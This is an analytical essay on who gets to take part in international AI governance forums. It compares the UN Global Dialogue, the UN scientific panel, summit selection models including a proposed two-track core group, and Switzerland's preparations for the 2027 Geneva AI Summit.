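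In the written submissions, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). The submissions were voluntary, so they are not a representative sample. But the governments' ranking makes sense, because a minister whose country has few data centres wants access to the technology. Indonesia's minister summed up her position as "capacity before compliance". Critics of closed summits have rarely discussed this disagreement. In 2023, critics asked for more governments and more civil society as if these were one demand, but the two groups may want different things, and only governments will negotiate the text for 2027.

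### The UN's scientific panel

The same resolution created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The UN Secretary-General had to publish selection criteria and hold an open call, which attracted more than 2,600 candidates. He then recommended 40 people for appointment by the General Assembly.

His criteria had to include expertise in AI or a related field, an interdisciplinary perspective, and a balance of regions and genders. Governments could nominate people, and he had to give them "due consideration", though he could choose others. UN employees could not serve. Candidates had to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date.

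The strictest rule for keeping the panel balanced is that no more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. At most four of the 40 can therefore be American or Chinese, although the panel reports that the two countries have about 90% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. There is no similar quota for disciplines. The members could in principle all be computer scientists with broad interests, but in practice they elected the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs.

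Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which the countries at Bletchley Park commissioned. The first full edition, published in January 2025, had contributions from 96 experts, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Created by | The countries at Bletchley Park | The General Assembly |
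| Leadership | A British ministry chose the chair | The 40 members elect two co-chairs |
| Other members | Advisers nominated by governments and international bodies; a group of writers | An open call, a list from the Secretary-General, appointment by the General Assembly |
| Subject | Capabilities, risks and safeguards of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of all non-military AI |
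| Time to first report | About 6 months | About 10 months |

An advantage of the UN panel's open call is that researchers could apply from countries that were not at Bletchley Park. The governments of those countries had no guaranteed adviser on the safety report. The safety report was produced faster, and its narrower subject allows more technical detail. The panel's preliminary report covers seven areas, including the economy, culture, democracy and child safety, so the panel needs social scientists and lawyers as well as engineers.

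The two groups have reached fairly similar conclusions. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues describe saw the same concerns in both reports, such as disruption to jobs and biological risks. Both reports also identify gaps in how developers measure risks before release. Neither group recommends policies. The panel's co-chairs thought doing so would politicise its evidence.

### Two older models

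The UN had open forums on technology long before the Dialogue. The Internet Governance Forum, which has met every year since 2006, brings governments, companies, engineers and civil society together on a nominally equal footing. An advisory group from all these sectors plans the programme, and organisations can propose their own workshops. The forum takes no decisions, so governments have little reason to keep anyone out and companies have little to fear. Its influence depends on whether people use what they learn there. *Open Forum #12 Ensuring an Inclusive and Rights-Respecting Digital Future*, a session summary by Digital Watch, reports that participants valued the forum as a place for dialogue but wanted it to have a stronger role and secure funding.

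The forum also moves between countries. Kenya is the host for 2026, so East African experts do not need the European visa they needed for the Dialogue. The five civil society coalitions urged the Dialogue's next co-chairs to attend the forum and consult people there before setting the Dialogue's agenda.

AI for Good, an annual summit in Geneva, is a much larger event. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, organises it. In 2025 it attracted more than ten thousand people from about 170 countries, according to *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025). Nobody needs a government's approval to attend, but the ITU charges for some passes and exempts certain kinds of participant from the fee.

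Such rules make attendance depend on money, even if they exclude nobody by name. A technology company can pay for ten passes out of its marketing budget, but a self-employed translator who has lost work to AI must pay for her own. She may not fit any of the categories listed for exemption. Even with a free pass, she would have to pay for travel and several nights in one of Europe's most expensive cities.

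Some sessions within the open event are also by invitation only. The 2025 day on AI governance included a two-hour lunch for 200 invited guests, about 2% of the people at the summit, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The ITU published the guest list, so others could see who had been there.

### Objections to open forums, and the replies

Open forums are slow. The General Assembly took eleven months to turn its decision of September 2024 into rules, and another ten passed before the Dialogue first met. Governments held two AI summits in the meantime. Tammsaar himself told reporters that AI was developing faster than anyone could react. Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, replied that nobody had to wait for all 193 states, because groups of countries from different regions had often moved first on climate and human rights. This is a good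 answer, but it implies that the urgent work may happen in smaller groups, whose members then have to persuade the rest.

A related worry is that a text acceptable to 193 governments will be too weak to be useful. The first Dialogue avoided this problem by not negotiating a text, and the co-chairs will face it in 2027. A weak text could still help a small ministry that has no AI policy and needs somewhere to start, but it would do little to restrain developers. Aneja and Gupta, who support the Dialogue's aims, argue that researchers and campaigners have already documented many of the harms on its agenda, and that more discussion cannot replace disclosure rules and enforceable limits.

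Governments may also use admission rules to keep critics out. Rasmus Lumi warned at a 2025 Freedom Online Coalition session that some countries were trying to "veto" civil society organisations "out of the room", according to Digital Watch's *Global Digital Governance & Multistakeholder Cooperation for WSIS+20*. The staff behind the Geneva meeting came from the ITU, UNESCO and two UN offices, all of which depend on member states for their mandates and much of their money. They told applicants which documents to send, but not the grounds on which they might be refused. An invited summit is no safer, because a single government makes the whole list. The UN could address this concern by publishing every refusal with a reason and preventing governments from blocking organisations in secret.

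Some critics fear instead that open forums mainly help companies, which can afford to send staff to every consultation and whose investment governments want. In the week before the Dialogue, the ITU's secretary-general, Rwanda's president and the head of the software company Salesforce launched an AI for Good Global Commission of about 44 members. Tanner and colleagues describe its members as heads of state, UN agency heads and executives, including those of Nvidia and Amazon, and mention no union or rights organisation. A meeting of governments alone would exclude the executives, but it would also exclude charities, and companies can still lobby ministers at home. The five coalitions prefer to keep the forum open and secure plenary speaking roles for civil society, with particular attention to workers, Indigenous Peoples and other groups that have less money for travel than companies do.

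## Proposed rules for choosing participants

Every state has a right to take part in the UN Dialogue, but a government, company or charity can attend an AI summit only on the host's terms. In early 2025, a policy memo by Velasco and colleagues proposed replacing this practice with written rules. It compares four ways of choosing participants and recommends combining two of them.

### Four selection models

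| Model | Who takes part | Main benefits | Main costs | Similar arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host-driven selection | Whoever the host invites | Quick decisions; guests who suit the subject | A different group each year; suspicion of favouritism | Bletchley Park |
| Curated membership | Countries that meet agreed criteria | Continuity; focused discussion; a known way to join | A few powerful countries may dominate; fair criteria are hard to agree on | OECD |
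| Blended model | A permanent core and the host's guests | Continuity with some new voices | Tension between members and guests | G20 |
| Universal participation | Every country that wants to | Wide legitimacy; the greatest range of views | Difficult decisions; weaker results; an overloaded agenda | UN Dialogue |

Letting the host choose participants suits a government with less than five months to organise a summit, as the UK had in 2023, but a country invited to one summit cannot count on being invited to the next. Velasco and colleagues suggest that a host could consult its predecessor and successor, an arrangement diplomats call a troika. For Geneva, the troika would be India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates.

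With curated membership, countries would no longer depend on the host's goodwill for an invitation, and governments outside the group would at least know how to get in. But the founding members have an obvious reason to choose criteria they already meet. Velasco and colleagues list computing power, with a question mark, as a possible measure. Outsiders could check this more easily than a claim to "leadership", but very few countries have companies that train models on the largest scale.

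A host using the blended model might invite Kenya to a summit on AI in farming while the permanent members continued their longer-running work. Kenya could contribute what it knows, but only the members could change the texts under discussion, and Kenya might not be there the following year to see what became of them. Universal participation avoids this two-class system, but every government may then want its own subject on the agenda and its own objections reflected in the text.

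All four models are for choosing countries. Velasco and colleagues expect the choice of non-state participants to be "somewhat easier", because only a handful of companies and laboratories work on advanced AI. This is true of developers, but it doesn't help a host choose among several thousand unions, charities and universities, which was the harder problem at Bletchley Park.

### Why small groups might agree more easily

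The preference for a small core has a long history in the study of cooperation. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that members of small groups are more likely to contribute to a shared goal, because each gets a larger share of the benefit and the others notice if someone does nothing.

Bargaining also becomes harder as more governments take part. Suppose every government must accept a text and each is 98% likely to do so. If they decided independently, a group of 16 would agree 72% of the time, the 29 endorsers of the Bletchley Declaration 56% of the time, and all 193 UN members 2% of the time. In practice, governments form blocs and drafters revise the text to win over objectors, so the chance of agreement falls much less steeply. But each revision may remove something other governments wanted.

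Velasco and colleagues cite the political scientist David Victor, who argued in 2006 for moving climate talks to a smaller group of the countries that matter most. About ten emitters, counting the European Union as one, produce roughly two thirds of the world's greenhouse gases. Advanced AI development is even more concentrated, so the argument should apply to it at least as well. But the argument depends on who is in the group as well as on its size, and a core that includes the United States and China has the same difficulty as the Manchester Compact.

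The main argument against small groups concerns compliance, because people left out may undermine what the group agrees. The political scientist Miles Kahler offered another argument in 1992. He found that large memberships had not prevented cooperation in international institutions since 1945, because governments had developed ways of coping with them, such as letting the major powers bargain first.

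The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to protect the ozone layer, supports both sides, because a fairly small group made the first deal but had to offer other countries acceptable terms before it could work worldwide. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed it at the start. China and India stayed out, and their growing production of refrigerators could have cancelled much of the benefit. Members restricted trade with non-members, which gave outsiders a reason to join, and in 1990 the richer members agreed to a fund to cover poorer countries' costs. China and India joined within two years, and every UN member now belongs.

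The founders of an AI core would need to offer something similar. Safety test results might be enough, since a government without its own testing body could use them. Access to computing power would attract more countries but cost far more.

### The two-track model

Velasco and colleagues recommend combining curated membership with the blended model. The summit would have one track on the governance of advanced AI, roughly what the British government called frontier AI, and another on how such systems could serve the public interest and how they might affect society.

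| | Track 1 | Track 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Governance and safety of advanced AI | Public-interest uses and wider effects on society |
| Countries | A core group that meets criteria | A wider group that the host invites or the core proposes |
| Agenda | A steering committee of core members | The host |
| Leading developers | Members or observers | No defined status |
| Results | Political declarations | Other kinds of result |
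| Extra meetings | Technical and ministerial meetings between summits | None planned |

#### Entry criteria and the suggested members

The memo names four possible criteria for Track 1:

- the country's AI capabilities;
- its legal authority over organisations that develop the most advanced AI;
- its concentration of expert talent;
- its existing or planned rules on AI.

Members would review the criteria from time to time. Velasco and colleagues join the four criteria with "and/or", so it is unclear whether a country must meet all of them or only one, and they set no thresholds. They still suggest 16 members: Australia, Canada, China, the European Union, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States.

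The "and/or" matters greatly to countries without a large AI industry. If good legislation alone were enough, a country such as Brazil or Kenya could qualify by passing an AI law, which a parliament can do within a few years. If capability were also necessary, these countries would have little chance in practice, because legislation can't create a rival to OpenAI.

#### What companies could do

Velasco and colleagues want the leading developers in Track 1 because governments need their technical knowledge and their cooperation in carrying out any agreement. They are less consistent about the companies' status. In one place they propose adding the companies to the track, or making them observers if only countries can be members. In another they describe the companies only as observers. Their final recommendations put the companies in a group that meets for "in-depth discussions and decision-making".

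An observer can usually hear the debate and perhaps speak, while a member can help to block a decision. A government considering a limit on training runs would want to know before the talks whether Google DeepMind was an observer or a member. Observer status fits better with the memo's other aims, since any rules would mainly apply to companies like Google DeepMind. Civil society has no defined place in Track 1, even as an observer, though Velasco and colleagues value its perspective and point to the French working groups as one way to include it.

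#### Agendas and hosts

The steering committee would keep a multi-year roadmap and update it with expert advice. Past, present and future hosts would carry it out together, so that subjects were not dropped when the summit changed hosts. The host would choose the Track 2 subjects and keep the final say over its own summit's results. It could therefore still prevent much progress at its summit on any part of the roadmap it disliked.

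The summit would move between regions. Track 1 countries in the region whose turn it was could bid to host, and the core members would choose the winner two years ahead. The United Arab Emirates could host under this rule, as could Japan, which has also shown interest, according to Global Network Initiative. Switzerland could not host because it isn't in the suggested core, which is odd given that the proposal also recommends neutral venues so that all the major AI powers will come.

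Regional rotation would run into a larger problem in Africa and Latin America. Velasco and colleagues give Africa as an example of a region that could take its turn, but their list contains no African or Latin American country that could make a bid.

### How the Bletchley group would divide

All 16 suggested members endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023. The other 13 endorsers would move to Track 2. The table sorts the 28 countries by the World Bank's income groups at the time and leaves out the European Union, which would be in Track 1.

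| | High-income countries | Low- and middle-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Track 1 | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, United Arab Emirates, United Kingdom, United States | China, India |
| Track 2 | Chile, Ireland, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Switzerland | Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Philippines, Rwanda, Türkiye, Ukraine |

Thirteen of the 18 high-income countries would keep a place in the main negotiations, compared with two of the ten others. All three African endorsers and both Latin American ones would lose theirs. Four G20 members (Brazil, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye) would move down, so the core group would differ from the G20, which the UK wants to use for its Manchester Compact.

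The proposal looks better when compared with the second day at Bletchley Park, when ten countries and the EU met the developers. The suggested core adds China, India, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Arab Emirates to that group. India, which was in a separate meeting that day, would join the core, and the two most populous countries would have a permanent say on advanced AI.

Some of the choices are hard to derive from the criteria. Ireland applies the same EU law on AI as Spain and the Netherlands, and several large American technology companies have their European headquarters in Dublin. Israel has a strong AI research sector. Kenya's omission is the hardest to explain, because it belonged to the international network of AI safety institutes. The network tests models, and Velasco and colleagues want the summits to work with it regularly. It had nine member countries when they wrote,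 and all of them except Kenya are in the suggested core.

### Would two tracks formalise exclusion?

Velasco and colleagues accept that people may see a curated group as elitist. They reply that countries with fewer resources already take part in global institutions that deal with wider AI questions, and that the core need not duplicate those.

This reply has become stronger since they wrote, because a Rwandan minister can now raise the loss of control over AI with most of the world's governments at the UN Dialogue.

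But it conflicts with Velasco and colleagues' reason for having a core, which is that no other forum is dedicated to the most capable systems. If they are right, a country sent to Track 2 has no equivalent forum for discussing those systems. The UN Dialogue can discuss them but has produced nothing like the 2023 testing agreement.

The 13 countries would also lose the role they had at Bletchley Park, where they discussed frontier AI and endorsed the resulting declaration. Velasco and colleagues propose concentrating political declarations in Track 1 and letting the host choose the subjects of Track 2. Nigeria, for example, might be able to discuss AI in health care but have no say in deciding when a model is too dangerous to release.

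Defenders of the model can fairly answer that host-driven selection guarantees these countries nothing. A future host could leave out Nigeria without giving a reason, whereas a core group with written criteria would have to explain the exclusion. This advantage depends on criteria precise enough for a rejected country to challenge the decision, and the present criteria are too vague for that.

A few changes would reduce the exclusion without making the core much larger. The African Union could have a seat on the same footing as the European Union, which would bring membership to 17. The core could send its drafts to Track 2 governments for comment and let them endorse the final text. It could also publish a short assessment of each applicant. These changes would not give Rwanda a veto over an agreement on testing, so the core would keep most of its speed, which is the reason for having it.

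The proposal would benefit some of the organisations behind it. Google DeepMind, where two of the authors work, would get a place in Track 1 as a leading developer. Henry de Zoete, one of the main authors, led the British government's work on AI at the time of the Bletchley summit, which was similarly divided into a core and a wider group. All the authors' institutions except the Simon Institute in Geneva are based in countries on the suggested list.

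These interests don't refute the arguments, and the thirty authors did not all have the same view; the memo states that authorship does not mean agreement with every recommendation. One of them, Sumaya Nur Adan, had earlier co-written the paper arguing that countries in the Global South can affect the risks from highly capable AI. Still, a group with more people from Nairobi or São Paulo might have drawn the line between the tracks elsewhere.

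### Travel money, visas and drafts

Other reformers have focused on what stops invited people from taking part. In May 2026, the Global Network Initiative and the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi held an online workshop with the Swiss communications office. The initiative is an alliance of technology companies, human rights groups, academics and investors. Participants split into groups for Africa, Asia, Europe, Latin America and North America to discuss what Switzerland should do for the 2027 summit.

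They most often asked for a fund for civil society travel and active help with visas. Those from poorer regions called this support a precondition for taking part. The fund need not be large. If a trip to Geneva costs 3,000 francs, including several nights in a hotel, a host could bring 100 people for 300,000 francs, or 5% of the roughly six million francs that Switzerland expects to spend on the main event. If the host alone chooses the 100, it may prefer people who are unlikely to criticize it, so an independent panel would be a better choice.

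The host can help most with visas by sending invitations early. People can apply for a Swiss short-stay visa up to six months before they travel, and a decision can take as long as 45 days. If the summit opens on 21 June 2027, a guest invited by the end of April would have about a week to collect documents, even if the decision took the full 45 days. Participants in the workshop also asked for remote access that works across time zones and for materials in languages other than English, which would help people who cannot travel at all.

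They also wanted civil society to have a formal part in setting the agenda. They mentioned the Internet Governance Forum as one model, where working groups continue between the annual meetings. The North American group asked whether Switzerland could create such a role and show how the contributions affected its decisions. Hickok and colleagues also call, more generally, for civil society and academics to move beyond representation into setting the agenda and making decisions. This is more ambitious than a travel fund, because the host would have to give up some control over its event.

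Another suggestion was a public register of the promises made at the summit, with a named person or body responsible for each, a deadline and a review before the next summit. The Asian group proposed asking for these details already in the session proposals. With a register, groups that did not attend could at least check afterwards whether a company had kept its promises.

People consulted in Zürich wanted the host to explain how it chose its guests, but participants in the workshop the following month did not ask for published selection criteria. The host could easily publish some. They could be as simple as a number of places for each type of organisation and region, with a sentence on what the host is looking for. Rejected applicants would still complain, but the host could point to the criteria to explain its decision.

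Seeing drafts early would help small governments most. EU member states saw the first draft of the Paris statement 27 days before the summit opened. If Switzerland planned a declaration and gave every invited government the same notice, it would have to circulate a text by 25 May 2027. A ministry with two AI specialists could then consult unions and universities in its country and send comments. But reluctant governments and companies would also have four weeks to weaken the text. The host could limit this by publishing the comments it received, so that anyone who wanted a sentence removed would have to say so openly.

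### What Switzerland has decided for Geneva

Swiss officials have described the summit as very open. In *From New Delhi to Geneva*, Thomas Schneider (2026), an ambassador and the deputy head of the communications office, promised to work with "all countries and all stakeholders" and called the Swiss "only" facilitators. He also announced help for communities with few resources in finding their way among the many AI forums and knowing where to speak up. Two Geneva-based partners, the DiploFoundation and the Geneva Internet Platform, are to provide this help.

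According to Global Network Initiative, officials at the May workshop named the participation of people and companies from the Global South as a priority. They also wanted to involve the international organisations in Geneva, including the International Labour Organization (ILO). This could matter a great deal to the unions shut out in 2023, because workers' representatives have their own seats on the ILO's governing bodies, alongside employers and governments.

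According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the Swiss government formally chose two priorities on 12 August 2026: AI as a driver of prosperity for all, and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. On the same day, it appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, as its delegate. She coordinates the preparations and is to attract high-ranking participants from Switzerland and abroad, so she will probably have considerable influence over who comes.

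#### The rule on sponsors

In June 2025, the Swiss Federal Council expected to pay for the summit from existing budgets, third-party contributions and sponsorship, at no extra cost to the state. It has since ruled that financial contributions will not influence the summit's strategic direction, official agenda or political outcomes.

This is a useful safeguard against a company paying to remove an awkward subject from the programme. But the published rule does not mention invitations, speaking places or private meetings with ministers, which a sponsor might most want to buy. It would be stronger if Switzerland also published each sponsor's name and contribution and stated that no donation buys a seat. The rule may not cover side events either. *Geneva AI Summit Scheduled for June 21 and 22, 2027*, from the business-backed association digitalswitzerland, announces a "major global side event"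 that the association is planning as an official partner of the summit.

The host also has commercial aims. Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026) reports a speech in Bern by Albert Rösti, whose department leads the preparations. He said the summit's most important goal was to show the world that Switzerland is the best place to invest in AI projects. According to La Télé, he had said at the UN Dialogue two months earlier that Switzerland would emphasise everyone's participation in AI, including that of developing countries. A summit can pursue both aims, but they compete for places on the stage, and Netzwoche describes the budget as rather small.

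#### The Road to Geneva

The main official way to take part before the summit is a series of events called the Road to Geneva. BAKOM describes it as a mix of thematic events and consultations, open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society. Organisations can announce their own events on the summit's website, and these join the official programme if the organisers approve them. In principle, a union in Lagos could hold a meeting on AI and work as part of the official preparations, which no group could do ahead of the Bletchley Park summit.

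Two of the events so far had a mainly Swiss purpose. At the first, the 15 September meeting where Rösti spoke, the organisers presented a campaign for AI skills in Switzerland. The second was a day-long conference near Lausanne on 10 November. Its organisers announced in C4DT's *AI Sovereignty* that it would examine how far middle-sized powers depend on American and Chinese AI, and work towards recommendations for Switzerland. Both are reasonable subjects for a host country. However, people who need a Swiss visa could not easily attend either event, and nothing in the official description commits Switzerland to respond to participants' recommendations.

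#### Admission to the summit itself

The summit will take place at Palexpo, a large exhibition and conference centre, so Switzerland could not easily justify a short guest list by a lack of space. BAKOM says that governments, international organisations, academia, the private sector and civil society will attend. Neither its announcement nor the government's decision of August 2026 sets out admission criteria, a number of places for each group, or an application procedure. They also leave open whether some sessions will be only for leaders and company executives, as in New Delhi. The organisers plan to publish further details on the summit's website as they settle them.

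Swissnex, Switzerland's network for science and innovation abroad, has published criteria for applicants to a programme connected with the summit. They must have an active role in public debate, policy or research, live in Switzerland and have a Swiss affiliation. They must also commit to producing something for the summit, such as a policy brief or an article.
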